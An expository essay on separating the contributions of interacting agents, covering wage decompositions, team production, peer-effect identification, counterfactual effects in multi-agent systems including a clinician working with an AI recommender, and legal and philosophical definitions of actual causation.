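log wage = worker's effect + firm's effect + chance variation

The full version also accounts for factors such as experience. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that the evidence comes from people who change jobs. If workers typically gain 10% when they move from a bakery to a mill, the mill pays about 10% more for the same worker. Two firms can be compared even if nobody has worked at both. If workers who move from a brewery to the mill typically gain 4%, the bakery pays about 6% less than the brewery.

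Such comparisons are possible only within a *connected set*. This consists of a worker, every firm that has employed them, everyone who has worked at those firms, and so on until no more workers or firms can be added. A firm that never loses or hires staff forms its own set, and its high wages could reflect the firm or its workers. *TWICE* (2026) notes that the relative levels of unlinked groups of firms "are not pinned down". Even within a connected set, adding the same amount to every worker's effect and subtracting it from every firm's changes no predicted wage. Researchers therefore fix the level by convention, for example by setting the average firm effect to zero, which doesn't affect comparisons between firms.

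The choice of method can considerably change the share of earnings variance attributed to firms. In the United States between 2007 and 2013, differences between firms made up 39% of the variance in log earnings. But Bonhomme and colleagues cite AKM estimates that attribute only 10% of the variance to firm effects and 59% to worker effects. A further 13% comes from *sorting*, the tendency of high-earning workers to work at high-paying firms.

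Figures like these can be wrong when only a few movers link many of the firms, for a reason similar to the one that affected the Sedins' ratings. Errors in the firm effects make firms look more different than they are. An error that raises a firm's effect also lowers the effects of its workers, which makes sorting look weaker than it is. In data from five countries, the uncorrected share of wage variance due to firms ranged from 12% to 24%, and a standard correction reduced it to between 5% and 17%. The sorting term was negative in three of the countries before correction and positive in all five afterward. These samples were very large, so a large dataset does not prevent the problem when too few movers link the firms.

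### Paying a team when only the total is visible

If nobody can tell who contributed what, people have less reason to contribute. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made this the basis of a theory of the firm in 1972. They described *team production*, in which the output is not a sum of separate products that an observer could measure one by one. Their example was two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Either man can shift some of the strain onto the other, and the loaded truck won't show it. Their solution was a monitor, who collects a different kind of data by watching the team. The monitor keeps whatever remains after paying the members, and so has a reason to watch carefully.

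The difficulty arises even when efforts add up. Suppose Ann and Bob can each add £10 to their joint takings by working, which causes fatigue that each would pay £6 to avoid. Both should work, since £10 is more than £6. But if they split the takings equally, anyone who slacks avoids £6 worth of fatigue and loses only £5.

Changing how the takings are split doesn't help if the split can depend only on the total. When the takings fall from £20 to £10, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to deter both Ann and Bob. It must cut each person's pay by at least £6, or £12 in total, but the takings have fallen by only £10. Bengt Holmström proved more generally in 1982 that, for a broad class of teams, no rule that shares out exactly what the team produces can make the efficient level of effort everyone's best choice.

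Holmström also showed that someone outside the team can solve this problem. If an outsider keeps all the takings whenever they fall short of £20, slacking costs either person £10, so both have reason to work as long as each expects the other to. The outsider can apply this rule without knowing who slacked, but it punishes the person who worked along with the one who didn't, and it doesn't show who was responsible.

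### When effects multiply

So far, each agent has added a fixed amount whoever else was present. Suppose instead that one person finds customers and another persuades them to buy. Ivy finds 30 customers a week and Jack finds 10. Kim sells to 20% of the customers she meets and Leo to 40%. The weekly sales of each pair are:

| | Kim sells | Leo sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Ivy finds customers** | 6 | 12 |
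| **Jack finds customers** | 2 | 4 |

Replacing Kim with Leo adds 6 sales if the partner is Ivy and 2 if it is Jack. An additive model must use the same figure for both partners, and the best-fitting one for this table is 4, which is wrong for each. Comparing the substitutions shows that Leo doubles whatever sales the partner makes possible. An analyst who recorded only the additive estimates would have missed this pattern. How to divide the extra sales between two people who each make the other more valuable is a separate question.

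Taking logarithms would make this table additive, because doubling a number always adds the same amount to its logarithm. Similarly, the AKM model uses log wages, so a worker's productivity and a firm's rate of pay can multiply to give the wage in pounds. But the model still doesn't allow a firm to raise skilled workers' pay by a larger percentage than other workers' pay. Bonhomme and colleagues report that an additive model of log wages approximated the variance of Swedish wages reasonably well, although they also found interactions between workers and firms.

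In hockey, Gramacy and colleagues tried adding effects for particular pairs of players and concluded that these offered little further insight. Their data may have been too sparse to reveal such effects. The records covered 18,154 goals and 1,467 players, but only about 27,000 of more than a million possible pairs had been on the ice together for a goal.

### Two components that always work together

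The effects of two parts of a single system can also be inseparable. Many AI agents choose their actions using a *world model*, a learned predictor of what each action would lead to, and a rule that turns its predictions into choices. Every ordinary episode uses both, so if the agent does badly, the prediction may have been wrong or the rule may have been poor.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, define the two parts of the loss by asking how the same rule would have done with a perfect world model:

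*A* = best achievable return − return of the rule with a perfect world model
*W* = return of the rule with a perfect world model − return with the actual one

The total loss is the sum of *A*, the rule's part, and *W*, the world model's part. *W* can be negative because a wrong prediction occasionally makes a poor rule produce a good choice.

They prove that the split may be impossible to recover from ordinary episodes. For any loss *c* up to the largest reward available in one step, there are two-step environments that produce identical episodes but divide the loss in every possible way, from all *A* to all *W*. Even an observer who knows the rule and the world model and watches any number of episodes has a worst-case expected error of at least *c*/2, which always guessing an even split achieves. The observer also can't do better than chance at telling whether the loss is all *A* or all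 *W*.

For example, a robot at a fork always goes left and earns nothing. Its world model wrongly predicts that the right-hand road is worthless too, and its decision rule looks only one step ahead and goes left if there is a tie. The right-hand road actually has 10 points on it. If they come at the first step, a correct world model would have sent the robot right, so the world model accounts for the whole loss. If they come at the second step, the decision rule would have missed them even with a correct world model, so the rule accounts for the whole loss. The robot never goes right, so its record is the same in both cases, and its world model is accurate about everywhere it has been. One trip down the right-hand road would show where the points are, and therefore which part caused the loss.

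Zhu and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, using 400 pairs of cases that had the same record but differed in the result of one untried action. Attribution from the record alone was right 50.25% of the time, and adding targeted trials of the missing action made it right every time. The theorem predicts the 50.25% figure for cases built to be ambiguous, and many real failures will be easier to diagnose. The perfect score depended on only one fact being missing, in worlds with 16 states and four actions. In a larger system, much of the work would be working out which trial to run.

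### Which substitutions help

When agents' effects add up, they can be separated even if no one ever works alone. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo only work in pairs. If Ann and Bob together move the cart 5 marks, Ann and Cleo 4, and Bob and Cleo 3, then Ann's effect is 3, Bob's is 2 and Cleo's is 1. In general, separating the effects requires that no agent's attendance be a weighted sum of the others'. This requirement is similar to the need for people with different habits when the actions themselves are hidden.

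Estimating effects that depend on who else is present requires much more variation in who works together. To see whether Ann and Bob help or hinder each other, an analyst has to compare runs with both, with only Ann, with only Bob and with neither. Allowing for every interaction among ten agents would take 1,024 line-ups. No sports season or labour market has nearly that many, which is one reason people use additive models even when they doubt them.

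Variation alone is not enough, because substitutions outside an experiment rarely happen by chance. If Bob's stand-in comes only on wet days, when the cart moves less, Bob will get credit for the dry weather, just as Ann got credit for Bob's effort when both tired in the afternoon. Basketball coaches likewise tend to bring on reserves once a game is decided.

In the wage data, people may change jobs because of a bad year. If a worker earns 5% less than usual, leaves for that reason and returns to her normal wage at a new firm, her move makes the new firm look 5% more generous even if both firms pay the same. These errors would cancel if equal numbers of people moved in the opposite direction for the same reason, but they may not. Bonhomme and colleagues describe evidence against this concern from Germany, where earnings showed no dip before people moved. They also report that men and women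 gain different amounts from working at the same firms, which a single effect for each firm cannot represent. The AKM assumptions are therefore not exactly true, but they are safer for describing wage inequality across a country than for predicting what one person would earn at one firm.

Random substitution removes the selection problem and is easy to do in software. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues measure an agent's importance by replacing its actions with random ones and seeing how much the team's reward changes. Because trying every combination of agents at every moment would take too many runs, they train a second set of programs to randomise as many agents as possible while keeping the team's reward close to normal. The agents that these programs usually leave unchanged are the important ones.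 In seven simulated tasks, the resulting explanations scored between 11% and 118% higher on fidelity than those of three existing methods.

The result depends on the chosen substitute. Replacing a goalkeeper with one who moves at random would ruin almost any team, which makes every goalkeeper look vital, but replacing him with a competent reserve might make hardly any difference. Gramacy and colleagues make the second comparison when they interpret their estimate of zero for the star goalkeeper Roberto Luongo as showing that he played no better than his backups. The measured change also includes how teammates react when one of them starts to behave strangely.

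## Separating the effects of agents who respond to one another

People in a group adjust to one another, so what each person does depends partly on what the others do. Additive models of hockey teams and wages leave this out. If the students in a class copy one another's study habits, each student's marks partly cause the other students' marks and partly result from them.

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) asked whether a researcher who observes only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. This is the *reflection problem*. Manski explained the name in a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, by imagining someone who watches a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Without knowing some optics, the observer can't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves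 the image, or something else moves both, no matter how many people and mirrors they watch.

### The reflection problem

Classmates may get similar marks for three reasons. They may imitate one another's behaviour. They may benefit from one another's traits, for example if educated parents help their children's friends with homework. Or they may simply have the same good teacher. Leave the teacher aside for now, and write

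*y* = *a* + *bY* + *cx* + *dX* + chance variation

where *y* is a student's mark and *x* is the student's own trait, say the parents' years of education. *Y* and *X* are the class averages of the two. The coefficient *b* measures imitation, *c* the effect of a student's own trait, and *d* the effect of the classmates' traits.

The class average *Y* depends on the same equation. In a large class the chance variation averages out, which leaves

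*Y* = *a* + *bY* + *cX* + *dX*
*Y* = [*a* + (*c* + *d*)*X*] / (1 − *b*)

Putting this back into the first equation gives

*y* = *a*/(1 − *b*) + *cx* + [(*bc* + *d*)/(1 − *b*)]*X* + chance variation

The researcher can estimate the constant, the coefficient on *x* and the coefficient on *X*. That makes three numbers for four unknowns. The coefficient on *x* gives *c*, but imitation and the effect of classmates' traits both end up in the coefficient on *X*. If *c* = 1 and the coefficient on *X* is also 1, all of these fit:

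| Imitation (*b*) | Effect of classmates' traits (*d*) | (*bc* + *d*)/(1 − *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 |

A researcher who assumes that neither influence is negative can rule out the last row and conclude that *b* lies between 0 and 0.5, a narrower range than the data alone allow.

The difference matters to a school that wants to know what tutoring would do. Suppose it tutors half of a large class, which directly adds 10 points to each tutored student's mark and doesn't change anyone's family background. If *b* = 0 and *d* = 1, the other half gain nothing. If *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0, imitation raises the gain in the class average from 5 points to 10, so the tutored students gain 15 points and the others gain 5. The school could therefore tell the two explanations apart by looking at the untutored students' marks, but only because it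 intervened.

All this assumes that the researcher knows who belongs to whose group. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Manski (1991) showed that without this knowledge, researchers may be unable to tell from data on behaviour whether social influence exists at all. Suppose they record students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. Students may be influenced by the achievement of others with the same ability and ethnicity, while ability has no direct effect. Alternatively, ability and ethnicity may affect achievement directly, with no social influence. Both explanations fit any such data, because the average achievement of students with a given ability and ethnicity is also the achievement that ability and ethnicity predict for each of them.

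### Friends of friends

In Manski's model, everyone in a group influences everyone else in it and nobody outside it. Real groups of friends overlap only partly. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows that this partial overlap is usually enough to separate imitation from the effect of friends' traits, if the researcher knows who is friends with whom.

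Their simplest case is a long line of students in which each student responds only to the next. Olga responds to Pete, Pete to Quinn, Quinn to Rosa, and so on. The outcome is how much each student takes part in sports and clubs, and the trait is family background. Leaving out constants and chance,

Olga's activity = *b* × (Pete's activity) + *c* × (Olga's trait) + *d* × (Pete's trait)

Pete's activity follows the same rule, with Quinn in his place. Substituting repeatedly gives these coefficients for Olga's activity:

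| Whose trait | Coefficient | If *c* = 1, *b* = 0.5, *d* = 0 | If *c* = 1, *b* = 0, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olga's | *c* | 1 | 1 |
| Pete's | *bc* + *d* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quinn's | *b*(*bc* + *d*) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rosa's | *b*²(*bc* + *d*) | 0.125 | 0 |

Unlike Pete's trait, Quinn's distinguishes the two explanations. Olga doesn't know Quinn, so Quinn's family background can affect Olga only by changing what Quinn does, which then changes what Pete does. Dividing Quinn's coefficient by Pete's gives *b*, unless *bc* + *d* is zero, in which case both coefficients are zero and the method can't determine *b*. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*.

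More generally, the method works when the average trait of people's friends' friends carries information beyond their own trait and their friends' average trait. It doesn't in a closed group. If three students are all friends with one another, each student's friends' friends are the same three people. Groups of different sizes can help, because one student's behaviour feeds back more strongly in a small group, but this feedback becomes negligible as groups grow. Bramoullé and colleagues also expect imprecise estimates when nearly everyone knows nearly everyone else.

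Researchers can cancel the influence of a teacher or school that affects everybody in a network equally by subtracting averages. This loses some information, but the students' effects on one another can still be separated if the network contains two students who are at least three friendships apart. The method fails for a star-shaped network, in which one student is everybody else's only friend.

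Bramoullé and colleagues applied the method to a national survey of American secondary schools in which students named their best friends at school. They found that friends' participation in recreational activities raised a student's own participation. The method depends on correct records of friendships, and a small error can make the researcher infer imitation where none exists. Suppose the true values are *b* = 0 and *d* = 0.5, but Olga and Quinn also know each other from outside school, and Quinn's background directly adds 0.25 per unit to Olga's activity. The survey lists only school friends, so the researcher believes that Quinn can affect Olga only through Pete, divides 0.25 by 0.5, and concludes that *b* = 0.5. The researcher can check this against the coefficient on Rosa's trait, which would be 0.125 if there were imitation but zero if the missing friendship were the only cause.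 But a survey that misses one friendship has probably missed others, which could distort this check too.

Correct records are not enough if students choose their friends for reasons that also affect the outcome. Bramoullé and colleagues give the example of popular students, who tend to befriend other popular students and also to join many activities. If popularity varies within a class and the researcher can't observe it, the method gives the wrong answer however large the sample. Their later survey, *Peer Effects in Networks*, says that networks generally solve the reflection problem "in the absence of correlated effects", and reviews separate remedies for when people choose their ties, such as random peers and random shocks.

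### Contagion or similar company

The tendency of similar people to associate is called *homophily*, and its effects can look like influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends after both were recently injured, and whose weight then changes. The injuries explain both the friendship and the weight changes, but an observer who didn't know about them could conclude that one student had influenced the other.

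The order of events doesn't settle who influenced whom, although it does rule out my behaviour this year as a cause of a friend's behaviour last year. In a made-up example, half the students at a college have a hidden taste for adventure. Each year, half of *those* students go climbing, independently of what anyone did before, and the other students never climb. Friends always share the taste or lack it together, so a friend's climbing last year predicts mine this year even though nobody influences anybody.

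| Comparison | Friend climbed last year | Friend didn't climb last year |
|---|---|---|
| All students: chance of climbing this year | 50% | 17% |
| Only students who didn't climb last year | 50% | 10% |

A friend who climbed must have the taste for climbing, so the student has it too. Looking only at students who hadn't climbed before strengthens the false sign of influence. Yet persuading a randomly chosen student to climb would not change whether their friend climbs.

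Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that data on a social network normally mix together homophily, contagion and the effect of people's own traits. Separating them takes strong assumptions about the social process, the adequacy of the recorded traits, or both. Imitation can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait, because even very simple imitation can produce a substantial correlation between an enduring trait and a choice that have no intrinsic connection. If people mostly befriend others from their home town and copy their friends' taste in music, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the town itself disposes people to like jazz.

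One popular test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee doesn't name Pat, a shared environment should affect them alike, so a stronger association in one direction looks like influence. Shalizi and Thomas give simple examples in which such an asymmetry doesn't identify a causal effect. For instance, people who are named as friends may differ systematically from the people who name them, which can also make the association stronger in one direction.

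Measuring every trait behind both the friendship and the behaviour would solve the problem in principle, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* points out that this requires extremely rich and expensive data, which existing network studies are very unlikely to have. Assigning students to roommates at random is more practical, and it rules out homophily because the roommates didn't choose each other. Sharing a room could still make them similar, though, and if one roommate's marks do affect the other's, Manski's question remains of whether the effect comes from the roommate's behaviour or traits.

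### Effects that pass through another agent's choices

Even when a log records who did what and in which order, it can be difficult to work out how an early action affected the outcome, because everyone reacted to it. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a *multi-agent Markov decision process*. At each step, the agents choose actions based on the current state, and the next state depends on the current state, the actions and chance.

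The *total counterfactual effect* of replacing one recorded action with another is

(expected outcome of the same run with the other action) − (outcome that occurred)

The later agents are free to respond, so their responses are part of the effect. An *agent-specific effect* isolates the part that travels through chosen agents. It takes three versions of the run to define. Take the cart again, with Bob making up whatever Ann leaves out:

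| Version of the run | Ann's push | Bob's push | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ann stands idle and Bob responds | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann pushes as she did, but Bob acts as if she had stood idle | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The total effect of Ann standing idle is 3 − 3 = 0, as in the opening example. But the effect through Bob is 5 − 3 = 2, so two effects of 2 marks cancel in the total.

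Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, turn this into a general formula. The total effect is the sum of a part that travels through all later agents' actions and a part that travels through the environment:

total effect = (third version − first version) + (second version − third version)

For the cart, that is 0 = 2 + (−2). The environmental part is the change we get from replacing Ann's push itself, with Bob already acting as he would in response.

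That last condition matters when effects don't add up. If the glass is back at the third mark and the outcome is whether it breaks, it breaks in all three versions, so the formula gives zero for both the agents and the environment. But if we replace Ann's push first and hold Bob at 1, the cart moves 1 mark and the glass doesn't break. If we then let Bob respond, it does. The same equations and the same run now give two large effects of opposite sign. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the effect through the agents and the effect with all later actions held fixed need not add up to the total, which is why their formula uses the less intuitive version. The sum is then always right, but the split still depends on which change comes first.

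### A patient, a clinician and an AI system

Triantafyllou and colleagues tried their measures on a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

In one failed run, the clinician accepted a recommendation at step 10 that included ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. The decomposition attributes 0.374 of this (45.6%) to how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) to the effect on the patient's condition.

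Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to refine judgements of blame. A clinician could be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond to it. Leaving out the AI system's responses would reduce the clinician's share of the blame for the action from 100% to 73.5%. This proposal is about what people ought to foresee, which the simulation can't test.

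The larger experiments show how often an action works through another agent. *Agent-Specific Effects* selected 9,197 alternative actions from failed runs, each of which would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. It also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI system, from never accepting its recommendations to always accepting them. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected changes to the AI system's recommendations had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. A different recommendation would have helped in those cases, but an investigator who saw only the total effect could wrongly conclude that the recommended treatment itself was much better for the patient.

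The effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, as it should with a sensible measure. An older kind of measure, which follows selected paths through the causal diagram, could give a positive effect through a clinician who never overrode anything.

The effects through separate agents don't generally add up to the joint effect through all of them. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the second study, the sum of the effects through the clinician and the AI system differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. The researchers therefore divide the joint effect among the agents using Shapley values, a method from game theory whose shares always add up to the total.

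The definition has an odd consequence in a second simulation, where a language model plans deliveries and two couriers carry them out. When the researchers forced one courier to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner changed its instructions. The method still attributed the whole effect to the courier's own later actions and none to the planner, because instructions alone don't move objects. Applied to an office, the same measure would rarely credit managers with any effect.

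### What depends on unseen noise

Simulating more patients could not confirm the 82% in the sepsis example. Suppose treatment A saves 60% of patients, treatment B saves 80%, and a patient died under A. The probability that B would have saved her could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, because the two percentages don't determine how many of the patients who die under A would also die under B.

Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*. If the possible results are ranked from worst to best and the unseen noise is treated as luck, this means that better luck never leads to a worse result, whatever the circumstances. A patient who dies under A is then among the unluckiest 40%. B fails only the unluckiest 20%, which is half of that group, so the probability that B would have saved her is exactly 50%.

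All the quantities in the following table also rely on the noise in different variables being independent, which rules out hidden common causes.

| Quantity | Does it need a further assumption such as noise monotonicity? |
|---|---|
| Average total effect of an action over many runs | No |
| Total counterfactual effect in one recorded run | Yes |
| Average effect through chosen agents | Yes, if the outcome comes more than one step later |
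| Effect through chosen agents in one recorded run | Yes |

Triantafyllou and colleagues report that the average in the third row remains unidentifiable even with experimental data. This is surprising because experiments can usually estimate averages. But this average concerns runs in which Bob reacts to a push that Ann didn't make, and nobody can stage such a run just by setting Ann's push.

Ordinary records also cannot refute noise monotonicity, because every process of this kind has a model that satisfies the assumption and produces the same records. In a simulation with a known mechanism, ranking the possible results wrongly could make the estimates considerably worse. The trends in the sepsis experiments held under five randomly chosen rankings, but this gives less reassurance about the figures for any single patient. The researchers suggest reporting bounds instead where the assumption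 is doubtful.

### Asking a driving simulator

With a simulator that contains all the agents, an investigator can change one agent and watch how the others respond, much as engineers can replay a team of language-model agents from a saved point. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, use a language model to run these tests. Given a question such as why a car changed lanes, the model can remove a vehicle, add one, or make one behave differently from a chosen moment. It uses the result to revise its explanation, then queries the simulator again, for up to ten rounds.

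In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right, and the second car moves to the left lane. When the language model removed the first car in the simulator, the second stayed in its lane. When it made the second car keep to its lane behind the first, the drive became slower and less safe. The model concluded that the second car had moved to avoid being held up. Without the simulator, one of the models had explained that the first car's manoeuvre "created space", which is nearly the opposite of what happened.

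Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios. A separate language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the researchers' own. Access to the simulator raised every model's average grade, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. For four of the five models, explanations produced with the simulator also helped the grader predict where a car was heading. They helped it predict the car's next action for only two models, and made those predictions worse for the other three.

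These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The standard errors of the grades were around 0.3, and the researchers used the best-scoring explanation from each series of rounds, while the comparison method had only one attempt. No human judged the explanations. The models also did badly when a vehicle was hidden from view and when another driver behaved irrationally, because they never tested for irrational behaviour. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might choose better tests.

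Even with a better language model, the results would still depend on the simulator, which has to reproduce how drivers react as well as how cars move. If its drivers brake later than real ones, its predictions of what a real driver would have done will be wrong. Removing a car from the simulation also shows only its total effect on the others. If removing the first car also changes a third car's path, the simulation shows what the second car would have done, but not whether it was responding to the first car's absence or to the third car's new position. Separating the two would take another run, with the third car held to its original path.

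*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) explains driving from recordings, without a simulator. Its method estimates the probability that a car in its current situation will fulfil some aim, such as avoiding a collision, and treats a high probability as a strong intention. Montese points out that this mixes up the car's choices with what its surroundings make likely. A car may be almost certain to avoid a collision because it is driving carefully, or because everyone else is getting out of its way. Montese is therefore working on a second figure, the highest probability the car could reach if it chose every action for that purpose. If a car had a 60% chance of avoiding a collision and could have reached 95%, it could have done much more to avoid one. If it could have reached only 62%, its own choices explain very little of the remaining risk.

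## Who caused the outcome when every action is known

Suppose we now know everything about the cart. Films show that Ann pushed 2 and Bob pushed 1, that neither reacted to the other, and that a glass standing at the first mark broke. We also know the equations, so we can work out what would have happened in any other case. Either push alone would have broken the glass. People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about whether Ann broke the glass, because they have different views of what makes an act an actual cause.

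### The but-for test

Law usually starts with the *but-for test*, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. With the glass at the third mark, Ann's and Bob's pushes both count as causes, since it took both to get the cart there. With the glass at the first mark, neither counts, since either push alone would have broken the glass. The test then implies that nobody broke it.

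This is *overdetermination*, in which more than one act was enough to produce the outcome. The London siege was a real case. Any of the three wounds could have killed the barrister, so under the test none of the marksmen caused his death. Describing the outcome more precisely is one way to fix this, since without the first marksman's bullet the barrister would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues object that the question was who caused his death, and that small details of the shooting are irrelevant to it. A precise enough description would also make the breeze that day a cause of his death.

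*Preemption* is harder still. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so neither throw passes the test. But most people are sure that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, so a good definition has to treat the two throws differently.

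*Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) sorts cases of overdetermination, in which more than one action would have been enough to bring about the outcome, into types. It notes that experts still disagree about which action is the cause in these cases. In one case, an assassin poisons a desert traveller's canteen, and a second assassin empties it before the traveller can drink. The traveller dies of dehydration. The second assassin seems to be the killer, but he only took away water that would have poisoned the traveller.

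### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition based on structural causal models in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 paper simplifies it. The idea is to apply the but-for test while holding some facts of the case fixed. A set of acts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The acts and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold those variables at their actual values and change the acts, the outcome does not happen.
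3. No smaller set of these acts meets the first two conditions.

If the set of other variables is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single act that passes that test is a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant acts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several acts, Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*.

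When the glass is at the first mark, it still breaks if we change Ann's push to 0, whether or not we hold Bob's push at 1. It also breaks if we change only Bob's push. It doesn't break if we change both, so the two pushes together are the cause and each is part of it. When the glass is at the third mark, each push is a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes these cases. The 2001 and 2005 versions don't, because they let us set other variables to values they never had. With the glass at the first mark, we could set Bob's push to 0, find that the glass then depends on Ann's push, and call her push a cause by itself.

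For Suzy and Billy, the model needs to include whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits it.

| Version of events | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | breaks |
| Suzy doesn't throw | no | yes | breaks |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit | no | no | survives |
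| Billy doesn't throw | yes | no | breaks |

The third row shows that Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does, and holding other facts fixed would not make the bottle's breaking depend on his throw. Nor is his throw part of a cause, since Suzy's is enough by itself.

This matches the common verdict, but the third row describes a strange world in which Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle and his rock misses. The definition also needs the extra variables to reach this verdict. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy have identical roles, and each throw is only part of a cause.

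Halpern shows how much the choice of variables can matter with a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. All three models below predict a fire in exactly the same circumstances:

| What the model records besides lightning, match and fire | Lightning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| Whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both | cause | cause |
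| Only whether there was a match without lightning | cause | not even part of a cause |

Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables in a model show which details of the fire we care about. That is reasonable for a scientist who can state a purpose in advance. But in a trial, the arsonist's lawyer would choose the third model, and no fact about the fire would prove it wrong. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at building causal models that favour their own side of a dispute.

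### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a rival test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without the act.

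With the glass at the first mark, Ann's push is a sufficient set by itself, and removing it leaves the set empty, so her push is a cause. Bob's push is a cause for the same reason. If a candidate wins a committee vote 11–0, no single vote passes the but-for test, but any six votes are sufficient and five are not. Every vote belongs to some group of six, so all eleven are causes under NESS. Under the 2015 definition, each vote is only part of a cause, because six votes must change to reverse the result.

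The NESS verdict is closer to how people talk, since few would say that Ann's push was merely part of a cause. But NESS has difficulty with preemption, because Billy's accurate throw also looks sufficient to break the bottle, which would make him a cause too. A defender of NESS can reply that a throw is sufficient only if the rock reaches the bottle while it is still intact, and Billy's never did. This reply depends on what "sufficient" means. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, criticises the test for lacking a clear definition of sufficiency and constructs one from structural equations. The repaired test gives the same verdicts as the 2005 definition on every example that Halpern and Pearl had discussed. This repair makes NESS more precise, but also less of an independent check on their definition.

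### The same equations with different verdicts

All the definitions so far use only the equations and the actual values of the variables. Halpern's 2008 paper, which credits the point to Ned Hall and Eric Hiddleston, argues that no such definition can match our intuitions. It compares the forest fire with a story in which an assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives.

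| | Forest fire | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | Lightning strikes | The assassin withholds the poison |
| Another condition | The arsonist drops a match | The bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Outcome if at least one condition holds | The forest burns | The victim survives |

The two models are *isomorphic*, meaning we can turn one into the other just by renaming the variables. Both conditions hold in both stories. Any definition that depends only on the equations and values must therefore treat the antidote as it treats the match. But most people think the match helped cause the fire, and that the antidote, which had no poison to work on, did not save anyone.

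The 2015 definition has the same problem. The antidote is no longer a cause by itself, but it and the assassin's change of heart together form a cause, just as the match and the lightning do. Halpern suggests that treating the antidote as part of a cause is "not so unreasonable", but accepts that intuitions may differ.

The main reply adds information about what is *normal*. It draws on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people imagining how an event could have gone differently tend to change its unusual features rather than its routine ones. Halpern ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and counts a counterfactual only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. Under this rule, we can show that the match mattered by imagining a forest with no lightning and no arson, which is more normal than what happened. We can't show that the antidote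 mattered, because that would require imagining a poisoning, which is less normal.

The approach also helps with failures to act. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. The patient would have been well the next day if any of the 100 had treated him, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause.

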